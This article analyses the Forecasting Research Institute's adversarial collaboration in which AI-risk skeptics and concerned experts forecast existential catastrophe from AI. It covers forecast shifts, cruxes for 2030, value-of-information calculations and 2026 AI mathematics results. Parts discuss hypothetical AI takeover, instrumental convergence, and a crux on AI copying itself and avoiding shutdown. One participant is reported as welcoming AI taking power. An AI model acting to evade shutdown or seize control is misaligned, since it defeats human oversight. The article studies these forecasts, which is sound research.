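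These thresholds made the concerned group more unusual than the skeptics. At least half of the XPT's superforecasters would have met the 1% limit, since their median for AI extinction was 0.38%. The XPT's median AI expert gave 3%, far below the 10% FRI was looking for in 2023. The 250-fold difference between the groups' first medians therefore results from whom FRI invited, and doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

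Open Philanthropy also helped choose the skeptics' reading and supplied one of the experts who answered their questions. As the funder, it had good reason to find strong advocates, so it is hard to attribute the skeptics' lack of movement to weak ones. But many of the concerned participants came from the network around this one organization.

### Eighty hours on one subject

FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the XPT, AI had been one of many subjects.

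The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum, as in the XPT, but this time each participant also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mainly events by 2030 that would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and asked follow-up questions. On the forum, they started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative.

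All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. FRI excluded a future in which all humans chose to become digital beings. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the event would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. A virus that terrorists designed with the help of AI could meet this test, so the skeptics' low forecasts covered misuse as well as hostile machines.

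The condition about world output confused at least one skeptic. A trillion dollars a year is $125 for each of 8 billion people, and this participant eventually worked out that a collapse to that level implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity. This was one reason they lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had earlier raised it, partly because they noticed that an event before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. A closer reading of the definition could therefore change a forecast by more than the skeptics' median changed in the whole study.

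### Who changed their forecasts, and why

Rosenberg and colleagues give these figures for the beginning and end of the project:

| Forecast of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

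The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. The skeptics' mean fell even though their median rose. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap. The highest forecast from a skeptic was 2%, and the lowest from a concerned participant was 2.4%.

In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can move it. The concerned participant in that position went from 25% to 20% because the reaction to AI risk over the previous couple of months had been more serious than expected. If that person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would not have changed, even though five others had lowered their forecasts. The skeptics' median also rose because of one person, who went from 0.1% to 0.12%. This participant was unsure how AI would develop over 77 years and thought people might come to depend on it too much to regulate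 it.

None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts. Six lowered them by a combined 55 percentage points, and 38 of those points came from the three who cited the response of policymakers and the public. The largest change was from 60% to 30%. That participant thought a shift in public opinion had made countries and companies more likely to coordinate to slow AI down, and pointed to a statement on AI risk that many leading figures in the field had just signed. The study coincided with an unusual burst of public attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without joining the debate, and participants who read about regulation may have thought harder about it because they were in the study.

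The discussions did lead one concerned participant to lower their forecast from 65% to 55%. The participant had decided that AI might take control of the world without killing everyone soon afterward, and gave that outcome a 10% chance. The forecast fell because the definition did not cover this kind of disaster.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The eleventh corrected a typing error, changing one in a billion to the intended one in a million. The mistaken figure is the forecast attributed to Claire above. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. That skeptic had become more worried about a period in which AI systems were gaining control but were not yet clearly superior to people, and about AI that felt no connection to humans. Another skeptic became more worried about instrumental convergence after discussing it with a participant,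 but still lowered their forecast from 3% to 2% because new regulation seemed likely to hold back open-source AI.

One skeptic, who began with a forecast of one in a hundred million, found a problem with it without seeing any new evidence about AI. On a call, the skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast by 2030 and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. If there is a 50% chance that the forecast will be one in a million in 2030 and a 50% chance that it will be unchanged, today's forecast should be the average of the two, or about one in two million. The skeptic saw the problem and multiplied the forecast by ten, then later by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

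Excluding the skeptic with the typing error, eleven of the 22 participants ended up closer to the other group than they began. That is a reasonable result for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many developed a more detailed one. They could also run an experiment together and see the result, whereas FRI's participants had no way to observe the outcome in 2100.

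The remaining gap between the groups was also far larger than in the XPT. The concerned group's median of 20% implied odds about 200 times the median skeptic's, while the XPT's medians for AI extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

### Could they explain each other's arguments?

After the XPT, Alexander and others suggested that many superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern. To test this, FRI ended the 2023 project by asking participants for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the other group's arguments for that side. The table is based on lists that Rosenberg and colleagues compiled from the answers.

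| Argument | Listed by its own side | Listed by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| *For lower risk* | | |
| Many things would have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People will probably control or stop dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm many people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
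| *For higher risk* | | |
| Past base rates are a poor guide to AI | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is very fast | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Yes | No |
| Powerful technology that people understand poorly is risky | No | Yes |

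Each group restated most of the other's arguments. After two months of reading and calls, the skeptics could explain instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, but their median forecast was still 0.12%. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain their low forecasts, at least for these eleven people.

Rosenberg and colleagues name the goals that AI systems will have, and the time before AI far surpasses humans, among the main sources of the disagreement, but the concerned group's list of skeptical arguments in the table includes neither. Some individuals made related points. Zoe mentioned that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to, and Quentin was impressed by how long companies might take to put AI to use. But FRI had asked for the best arguments, so the survey can't show whether participants left an argument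 out because they didn't understand it or because they understood it and thought it weak.

FRI's staff also decided themselves which answers matched. In a stricter test, each group would have read unsigned summaries of its own view, some written by its members and some by opponents, and tried to tell them apart. If the skeptics could not pick out the opponents' versions, that would have shown that the concerned group could argue the skeptical case convincingly, though people can do that without ever having taken an argument seriously.

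The participants were less sure than FRI that they had understood each other. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. FRI never asked all the participants directly whether the other side had understood them.

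Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, and the evidence that the skeptics understood their opponents is better than the evidence for the reverse. The skeptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project and had extra reading and sessions with experts. The concerned participants had less time to absorb the skeptics' outlook, although they may have encountered it often enough outside the study.

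FRI's staff noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and answered more email, and wondered whether they were more conscientious, though the skeptics may just have had more free time. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked whether a smaller group that got on well, with research assistants and time together in person, would make more progress, but its later AI projects took other forms. In August 2024, it released a study that used expert forecasts to build trees of conditional probabilities about AI risk. It has since announced a project that will track forecasts over time. That project won't bring opponents together to talk, but repeated forecasts could show whether people respond to events, which two months of debate could barely test.

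### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its power

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. FRI called such systems "powerful AI" and proposed to settle the question by polling a panel of American economists. The answer would be yes if more than 60% of them agreed that AI had reached this level.

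The two groups had very different ideas about what such AI would do, despite this apparently large area of agreement. FRI asked for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the growth rate in the XPT survey's definition of TAI. The skeptics gave 2% and the concerned group gave 43%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

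FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. To count, AI would have to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean that they gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

The skeptics expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking this century, but to take another 350 years or more to become the dominant force. In follow-up calls with FRI, three of them said they thought some tasks would still need people, robots were progressing slowly, and AI might run short of useful training data. Two said they would change their minds about AI's progress if it could learn from sight, sound and touch as humans do, because they expected only limited gains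 from training on more text.

They also described futures in which the question would have no clear answer. AI might stay a tool, with effects like those of the internet, or humans and AI might gradually merge. AI might also contribute to a collapse of civilization, after which the survivors would rebuild and either control AI or do without it. These ideas explain some of the 350-year gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues list it as a subject for further research.

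A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the question about displacement hard to interpret. It was unclear whether AI would have displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or chose AI successors they trusted to manage their resources. The reader suggested asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of humans in ability as humans are ahead of field mice. That would separate how capable AI becomes from what people allow it to do, which seem very different judging by the skeptics' answers.

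Some participants would not have regarded displacement as bad. One skeptic thought a vastly superintelligent AI would obviously take power, and this person would be upset in most situations if it didn't. They expected the AI to have learned broadly human values, because people would have trained it on human data and its predecessors would have been similar AI systems. So a date of 2045 or 2450 is a forecast of when AI will dominate, rather than of a disaster.

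### Beyond extinction and safety

At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked everyone to divide probability among eleven outcomes for the period up to 2100, excluding extinction from causes other than AI. It measured well-being on a scale from 0 to 10, using the average life evaluation in the middle-ranked country. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7. "Population halved" in the table means a fall to below half the 2023 level.

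| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population halved through powerful AI or its use, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| AI in use, population not halved, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
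| AI in use, population not halved, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI's unintended effects | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |
| Something else | 1% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 78% and 92%, because medians of separate answers need not total 100%. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but some differences are very large.

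The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed mainly about whether an AI would intentionally kill everyone without being told to. Their forecasts differed most on this outcome, where the concerned group's median before rounding was 800 times the skeptics'. For extinction through human misuse of AI, it was about 18 times as high. For every outcome in which humanity survives, the two medians were within a factor of about five.

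The concerned group was also much more hopeful about the best outcome, a world with AI in wide use and well-being above 8. It gave this outcome a 38% chance, compared with the skeptics' 13.5%, and considered it the most likely outcome. The skeptics considered a middling outcome most likely and powerful AI that hardly anyone uses second most likely. The concerned participants expected AI to have huge effects but were unsure whether those effects would be wonderful or fatal.

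The order reverses for miserable futures. The skeptics gave a total of 6.5% to the two outcomes with well-being below 4, while the concerned group gave them 3%. In one of these outcomes, people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example by building a global surveillance state. The median skeptic gave this outcome 4%, more than at least three-quarters of the concerned participants did.

Asking only about extinction would have missed almost all of the risk the skeptics saw in AI. Their median forecasts for bad outcomes from AI this century add up to about 7.6%. They put extinction at less than one in a thousand, which is under 1% of that total. A halved population makes up about 13% of it and low well-being about 86%. In the concerned group's forecasts, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the total.

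The reader who found the displacement question confusing raised the same problem, but as someone who largely agreed with the concerned group. This reader thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. A person with that view who gave those outcomes a 25% chance would give extinction only 5%, and FRI might have excluded them from the concerned group as too optimistic.

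This survey is the closest FRI came to dividing up the remainder in its forecasts of AI catastrophe, but the categories don't match. A disaster that killed 30% of humanity would be a catastrophe in the XPT, but in this survey it could count as a future in which the population has not halved. The survey also has no category for loss of control, so a world permanently ruled by an AI that kept people content would appear in the same row as a free and prosperous society. The middle row is even broader, covering both a world that scores 4.5, well below today's score, and one that scores 7.5.

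### The next thousand years

FRI then grouped six outcomes: the three kinds of extinction, the halved population and the two kinds of low well-being. For each of three periods, it asked for the chance that at least one of them would happen.

| At least one of the six bad outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
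| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The totals of 30% and 40% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the first three rows instead gives almost identical totals, 39.6% for the skeptics and 39% for the concerned group. The skeptics' two totals differ because each row is a separate median.

The skeptics forecast more risk after 2100 than the concerned group did. This is only partly because the concerned group had already assigned much of its probability to this century. If none of the six outcomes happens by 2100, the skeptics' medians imply a 13% chance of one in the following hundred years, and the concerned group's imply about 5%. The concerned group thought humanity faces a single dangerous period and will probably be safe for a very long time if it gets through the next few decades. The skeptics expected the danger from AI to grow slowly and last.

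The disagreement shrinks at each step as the question becomes broader:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| One of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| One of the six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

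Broadening the question from existential catastrophe to the six bad outcomes, with the deadline still at 2100, reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6. Extending the deadline by more than nine centuries then reduces it to 1.3. So the kind of harm affects the ratio more than the date does. In percentage points, though, only the longer deadline narrows the gap, which is about 20 points for existential catastrophe by 2100, 27 for the six outcomes by 2100 and 10 for the six outcomes over a thousand years.

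Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups agree more about the long run, but it deserves some caution. Almost anyone will give a sizable probability to a question that includes enough bad outcomes over enough centuries, and the ratio between two sizable probabilities can't be very large. Nobody has practice forecasting the year 3000, and an answer of 30% or 40% may mean little more than "quite possible, but probably not". The answers also don't fit together perfectly. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, but its medians for extinction and a halved population add up to only 20.5%.

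The agreement is still informative, because the skeptics could easily have answered 1%. They evidently didn't regard AI as an ordinary technology that people would soon learn to manage. But the agreement would not settle an argument about what to do now. Later generations will have better knowledge and more time to deal with the danger if most of it comes after 2100, but people already at work will have to deal with it if most of it comes before 2045.

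### Slow change, or a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Inventions take decades to spread, old technologies persist, and events rarely unfold as a theory predicts. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals and other less intelligent species after humans arrived. They thought humanity's prospects would become poor as soon as AI was much more capable than people.

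Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied the rule to the claim that AI will kill everyone, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that people can live safely beside something smarter. Evidence was thin in 2023, so treating either claim as extraordinary meant accepting the other by default.

People who start with very different forecasts can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned participant puts it at 25%, and both learn something that doubles the odds. The skeptic moves to 0.2% and the concerned participant to 40%. Both have updated correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To agree, they would need overwhelming evidence, or one of them would have to accept that their starting point was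 wrong.

The participants also trusted different kinds of reasoning. On a call with Wesley, Blake said that the individual points in the case for concern seemed reasonable, but that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Gus distrusted all thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Wesley thought the basic argument, which a skeptic may see as a long chain of speculation, was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

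Both sides accepted that their approach could be wrong. The concerned participants knew that people had often predicted upheavals from technologies that turned out to matter little. The skeptics knew that large changes sometimes come quickly and that no past event perfectly matches advanced AI. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups often talked past each other. Concerned participants would ask what was wrong with an argument, and skeptics would answer that the distant future is hard to predict. When skeptics asked exactly how AI would kill everyone, concerned participants would reply with a general theory.

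One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after checking a precedent. They had relied on the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, then found evidence that the record was less bleak than it had seemed. The change was modest, but it shows that facts can shift even a forecaster's starting point when that starting point depends on a specific claim about the past. The claim that the world usually changes slowly is much harder to check, because the answer depends on which changes one counts.

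The explanation based on outlook rests mainly on what participants wrote and said, because FRI didn't measure their general beliefs before the study. FRI also can't separate the effect of outlook from that of the groups' other differences. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. Superforecasters build their reputations on questions where little usually changes within a year or two, while AI safety researchers work on the ways a new technology could go wrong. Each profession may teach its members a way of thinking, attract people who already think that way, or surround them with friends who do. FRI lists training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes and doesn't claim to know which matters most.

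The skeptics objected largely to theoretical arguments, and said they would take a real demonstration of dangerous AI more seriously. Such demonstrations could come well before 2100, so FRI asked both groups to estimate how much particular events by 2030 would change their forecasts.

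## Which events by 2030 would change minds

FRI's staff and the 2023 participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. FRI also wrote four more detailed questions and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. Of the 37 questions, 36 had deadlines around 2030, and one of the detailed questions covered economic growth up to 2070.

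For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen, and the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI then calculated what each participant should forecast if the event didn't happen. It could do this because a forecaster's current estimate of catastrophe should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is.

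Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that were both uncertain and informative. A disaster that would alarm everyone makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen by 2030, because people will probably have learned very little by then. FRI measured both how much finding out whether an event happened should change one person's forecast and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

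### The value of information

The value of information is the improvement in accuracy that a forecaster expects from learning whether an event happened. FRI measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to an event that happens scores −0.70 in base-10 logarithms, and one who gives it 28% scores −0.55.

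With simpler letters than FRI uses, the formula is:

Value of information = *c* × D(*r*₁, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*r*₀, *r*)

Here *r* is the forecaster's current estimate of the risk and *c* is the chance she gives the event. Her estimate of the risk becomes *r*₁ if the event happens and *r*₀ if it doesn't. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

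D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

If *p* is the better estimate, D(*p*, *q*) is the improvement in score that she can expect from replacing *q* with *p*.

In FRI's example, a forecaster called Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't, so the average weighted by probability stays at 20%. In base-10 logarithms, D(28%, 20%) is about 0.0080 and D(15.7%, 20%) is about 0.0027. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 and adding them gives a value of information of about 0.0045.

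That number is hard to interpret alone, so FRI compares it with the value of knowing the outcome. If Alice could learn whether AI will cause a catastrophe, she would expect her score to improve by 0.217. She would expect only about 2% of that improvement from learning the answer to the question about copying and shutdown. The answer could raise her forecast by eight points, but she would still be almost as unsure about what will happen by 2100.

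### Why a low forecast has little room to rise

Someone who forecasts a 0.1% risk cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%. The current forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the person's possible future forecasts. A 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average, so the forecast would have to fall to zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, the chance of rising to 5% is at most 2%.

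Skeptics could therefore expect to learn very little in absolute terms. Knowing the outcome for certain would be worth 0.0034 to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and 0.244 to someone who puts it at 25%, about 71 times as much. To compare the two groups fairly, FRI also expressed each question's value as a percentage of what certainty would be worth to the same person.

Suppose a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% gives an event a 1% chance and would raise the forecast to 1% if it happened. The question's value to the skeptic is about 0.00006, far below Alice's 0.0045. But as a share of what certainty would be worth to each of them, the two questions are about equally informative, at 1.8% for the skeptic and 2.1% for Alice.

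### The best shared question

The question most likely to bring the groups closer concerned METR, formerly ARC Evals, which tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. FRI asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can make workable plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

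The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. That group's median forecast would be 25% if the evaluators reached this conclusion and 22.8% if they didn't.

The concerned group's median barely changes after a positive finding because its members disagreed about what one would mean. Xander would add ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would worry a bit less, because having evaluators good enough to catch the behavior by 2030 would be reassuring. Among the skeptics, only James doubted that these abilities were very likely to be dangerous. James pointed out that a model might barely have them, that the finding wouldn't require any model to have harmed anyone with them, and that people would probably strengthen their defenses in response.

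FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination, compares two people's disagreement now with their expected disagreement once they know the answer:

Value of discrimination = G(*a*, *b*) − [*m* × G(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *m*) × G(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

Here *a* and *b* are the two people's current forecasts. As before, the subscript 1 marks their forecasts if the event happens and 0 their forecasts if it doesn't. G(*a*, *b*) is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), the sum of what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The two people may disagree about how likely the event is, so FRI uses a compromise probability, *m*. To calculate it, FRI converts both people's probabilities to odds, takes the square root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability. If the formula gives a positive value, the two people should expect to disagree less, and if it gives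 a negative value, they should expect to disagree more.

For each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, FRI calculated what share of their disagreement the evaluators' question would remove. Blake and Yael were the median pair.

| Forecast of AI existential catastrophe | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
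| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise probability is about 22%. Their disagreement on the logarithmic measure is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a positive finding and fall to 0.401 without one. Weighting these two outcomes by the compromise probability gives an expected disagreement of 0.466, about 5% below the current level.

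Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a narrowing of 1.2 points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a narrowing of about 1.0 point. By either calculation, the best shared question would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement unresolved.

The table also shows that a positive finding would drive Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect to converge only because a negative finding is more likely and would make Yael less worried. Skeptics would have to wait until the end of 2030 for a negative finding.

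Most other skeptics gave the finding a much lower chance than Blake did but would react to it more strongly. FRI also calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group's probabilities for each event were correct. Under that assumption, the value of the evaluators' question to the median skeptic rose about 120-fold. So the skeptics expected to learn little from the evaluators mainly because they thought a positive finding was very unlikely.

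### What each side wanted to know

The table gives both groups' median forecasts for some of the events. The first three events were among the most informative for the concerned group, and the next three were among the most informative for the skeptics. In the "Risk" columns, the first figure is the forecast of existential catastrophe if the event happens and the second is the forecast if it doesn't.

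| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
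| The XPT's median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
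| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

Each group would learn most by 2030 if people like its own members changed their minds. For skeptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it makes these questions less useful as early warnings, because they don't identify that information.

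The question most likely to widen the gap between the groups is also whether alignment researchers will halve their estimates. Riley, whose forecast was 30%, gave a 20% chance that they would. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's forecast was close to zero and wouldn't change in either case, so the most likely outcome, that the researchers don't halve their estimates, would leave Riley and Claire further apart.

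Apart from their peers' opinions, the concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment was working. The skeptics wanted to know whether anyone could build something capable of killing everyone and whether AI would seek power in practice. A breakthrough in alignment theory could settle the matter for many concerned participants, but it would not change a typical skeptic's forecast because the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments.

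At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was worth a larger share of certainty than the group's top-ranked question. The median participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of certainty in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. Because each group had only eleven people, FRI tested its rankings by repeatedly resampling the answers. The concerned group's top questions stayed fairly stable, but much of the skeptics' ranking below the first few questions was noise.

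The answers also depended on how long people thought. FRI asked twice about two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. In the quick version, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. In the longer version, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage, it was 17%, below their starting forecast. One participant would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. Perhaps some participants pictured AI getting out of control while others pictured governments finally acting.

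Participants may not know in advance how they will react to events. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to have little effect on their forecasts, but three of them lowered those forecasts during the study because of how policymakers and the public responded.

### Popular questions that moved neither side

Six questions had no value of information for the median participant in either group, including several that people often bring up in arguments about AI:

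- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI would write five academic review articles for respectable journals and five of Apple's top-ten apps without human help
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ at least twofold in how many see AI as a top priority
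- whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing instrumental convergence
- whether at least 40% of a panel of scientists from other fields would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation

Some of these questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but Ume, a concerned participant, thought examples of it would be easy to produce, and Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Growth of 4% wouldn't have surprised many participants either, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 did matter to the concerned group. To its median member, the answer was worth 8.9% as much as certainty, more than the answer to any question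 about 2030.

### What had happened by December 2026

The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's estimate.

This had happened by late 2026. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, in September. The company had announced in May that a language model had resolved a well-known Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and in October it released hundreds of new results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann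 hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about the distribution of prime numbers and is on both the Millennium list and Hilbert's.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

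The formal answer to FRI's question depends on whether a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people identified the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system. People contributed a lot to the Riemann hypothesis work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. However, Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The panel could also answer yes based on Navier–Stokes alone.

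Neither side had expected such an event to matter much. The skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't, so a success would, if anything, make its members slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts without detailed explanations. The concerned participants may have thought that an AI good at mathematics could help with alignment, while the skeptics already expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work this century.

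Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, who called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also raises the possibility that the ability to prove difficult theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Most skeptics would probably find that more plausible. The proof also doesn't show what goals an AI would have or whether people could control it.

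Despite the 2023 answers, people may still have reason to change their minds. Participants had to imagine a success at any time before 2030, but a success that comes years early is stronger evidence of rapid progress than one just before the deadline. Two Millennium problems were solved within three months of each other in 2026. Even superforecasters whom FRI surveyed that year gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

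The programming question was whether AI could reliably produce bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines by the start of 2030, with the details left to a Metaculus question. Alpöge's proof is 1,700 times that length and has passed its checks, but it doesn't settle the question, because one library made over months with an expert's guidance doesn't show that AI can do this reliably. A proof in Lean also differs from ordinary software, which can run without errors and still do something its users don't want. A yes wouldn't change the median skeptic's forecast. The concerned group's median would be 25% after a yes and 16% after a no, so its members would change their forecasts mainly if AI failed.

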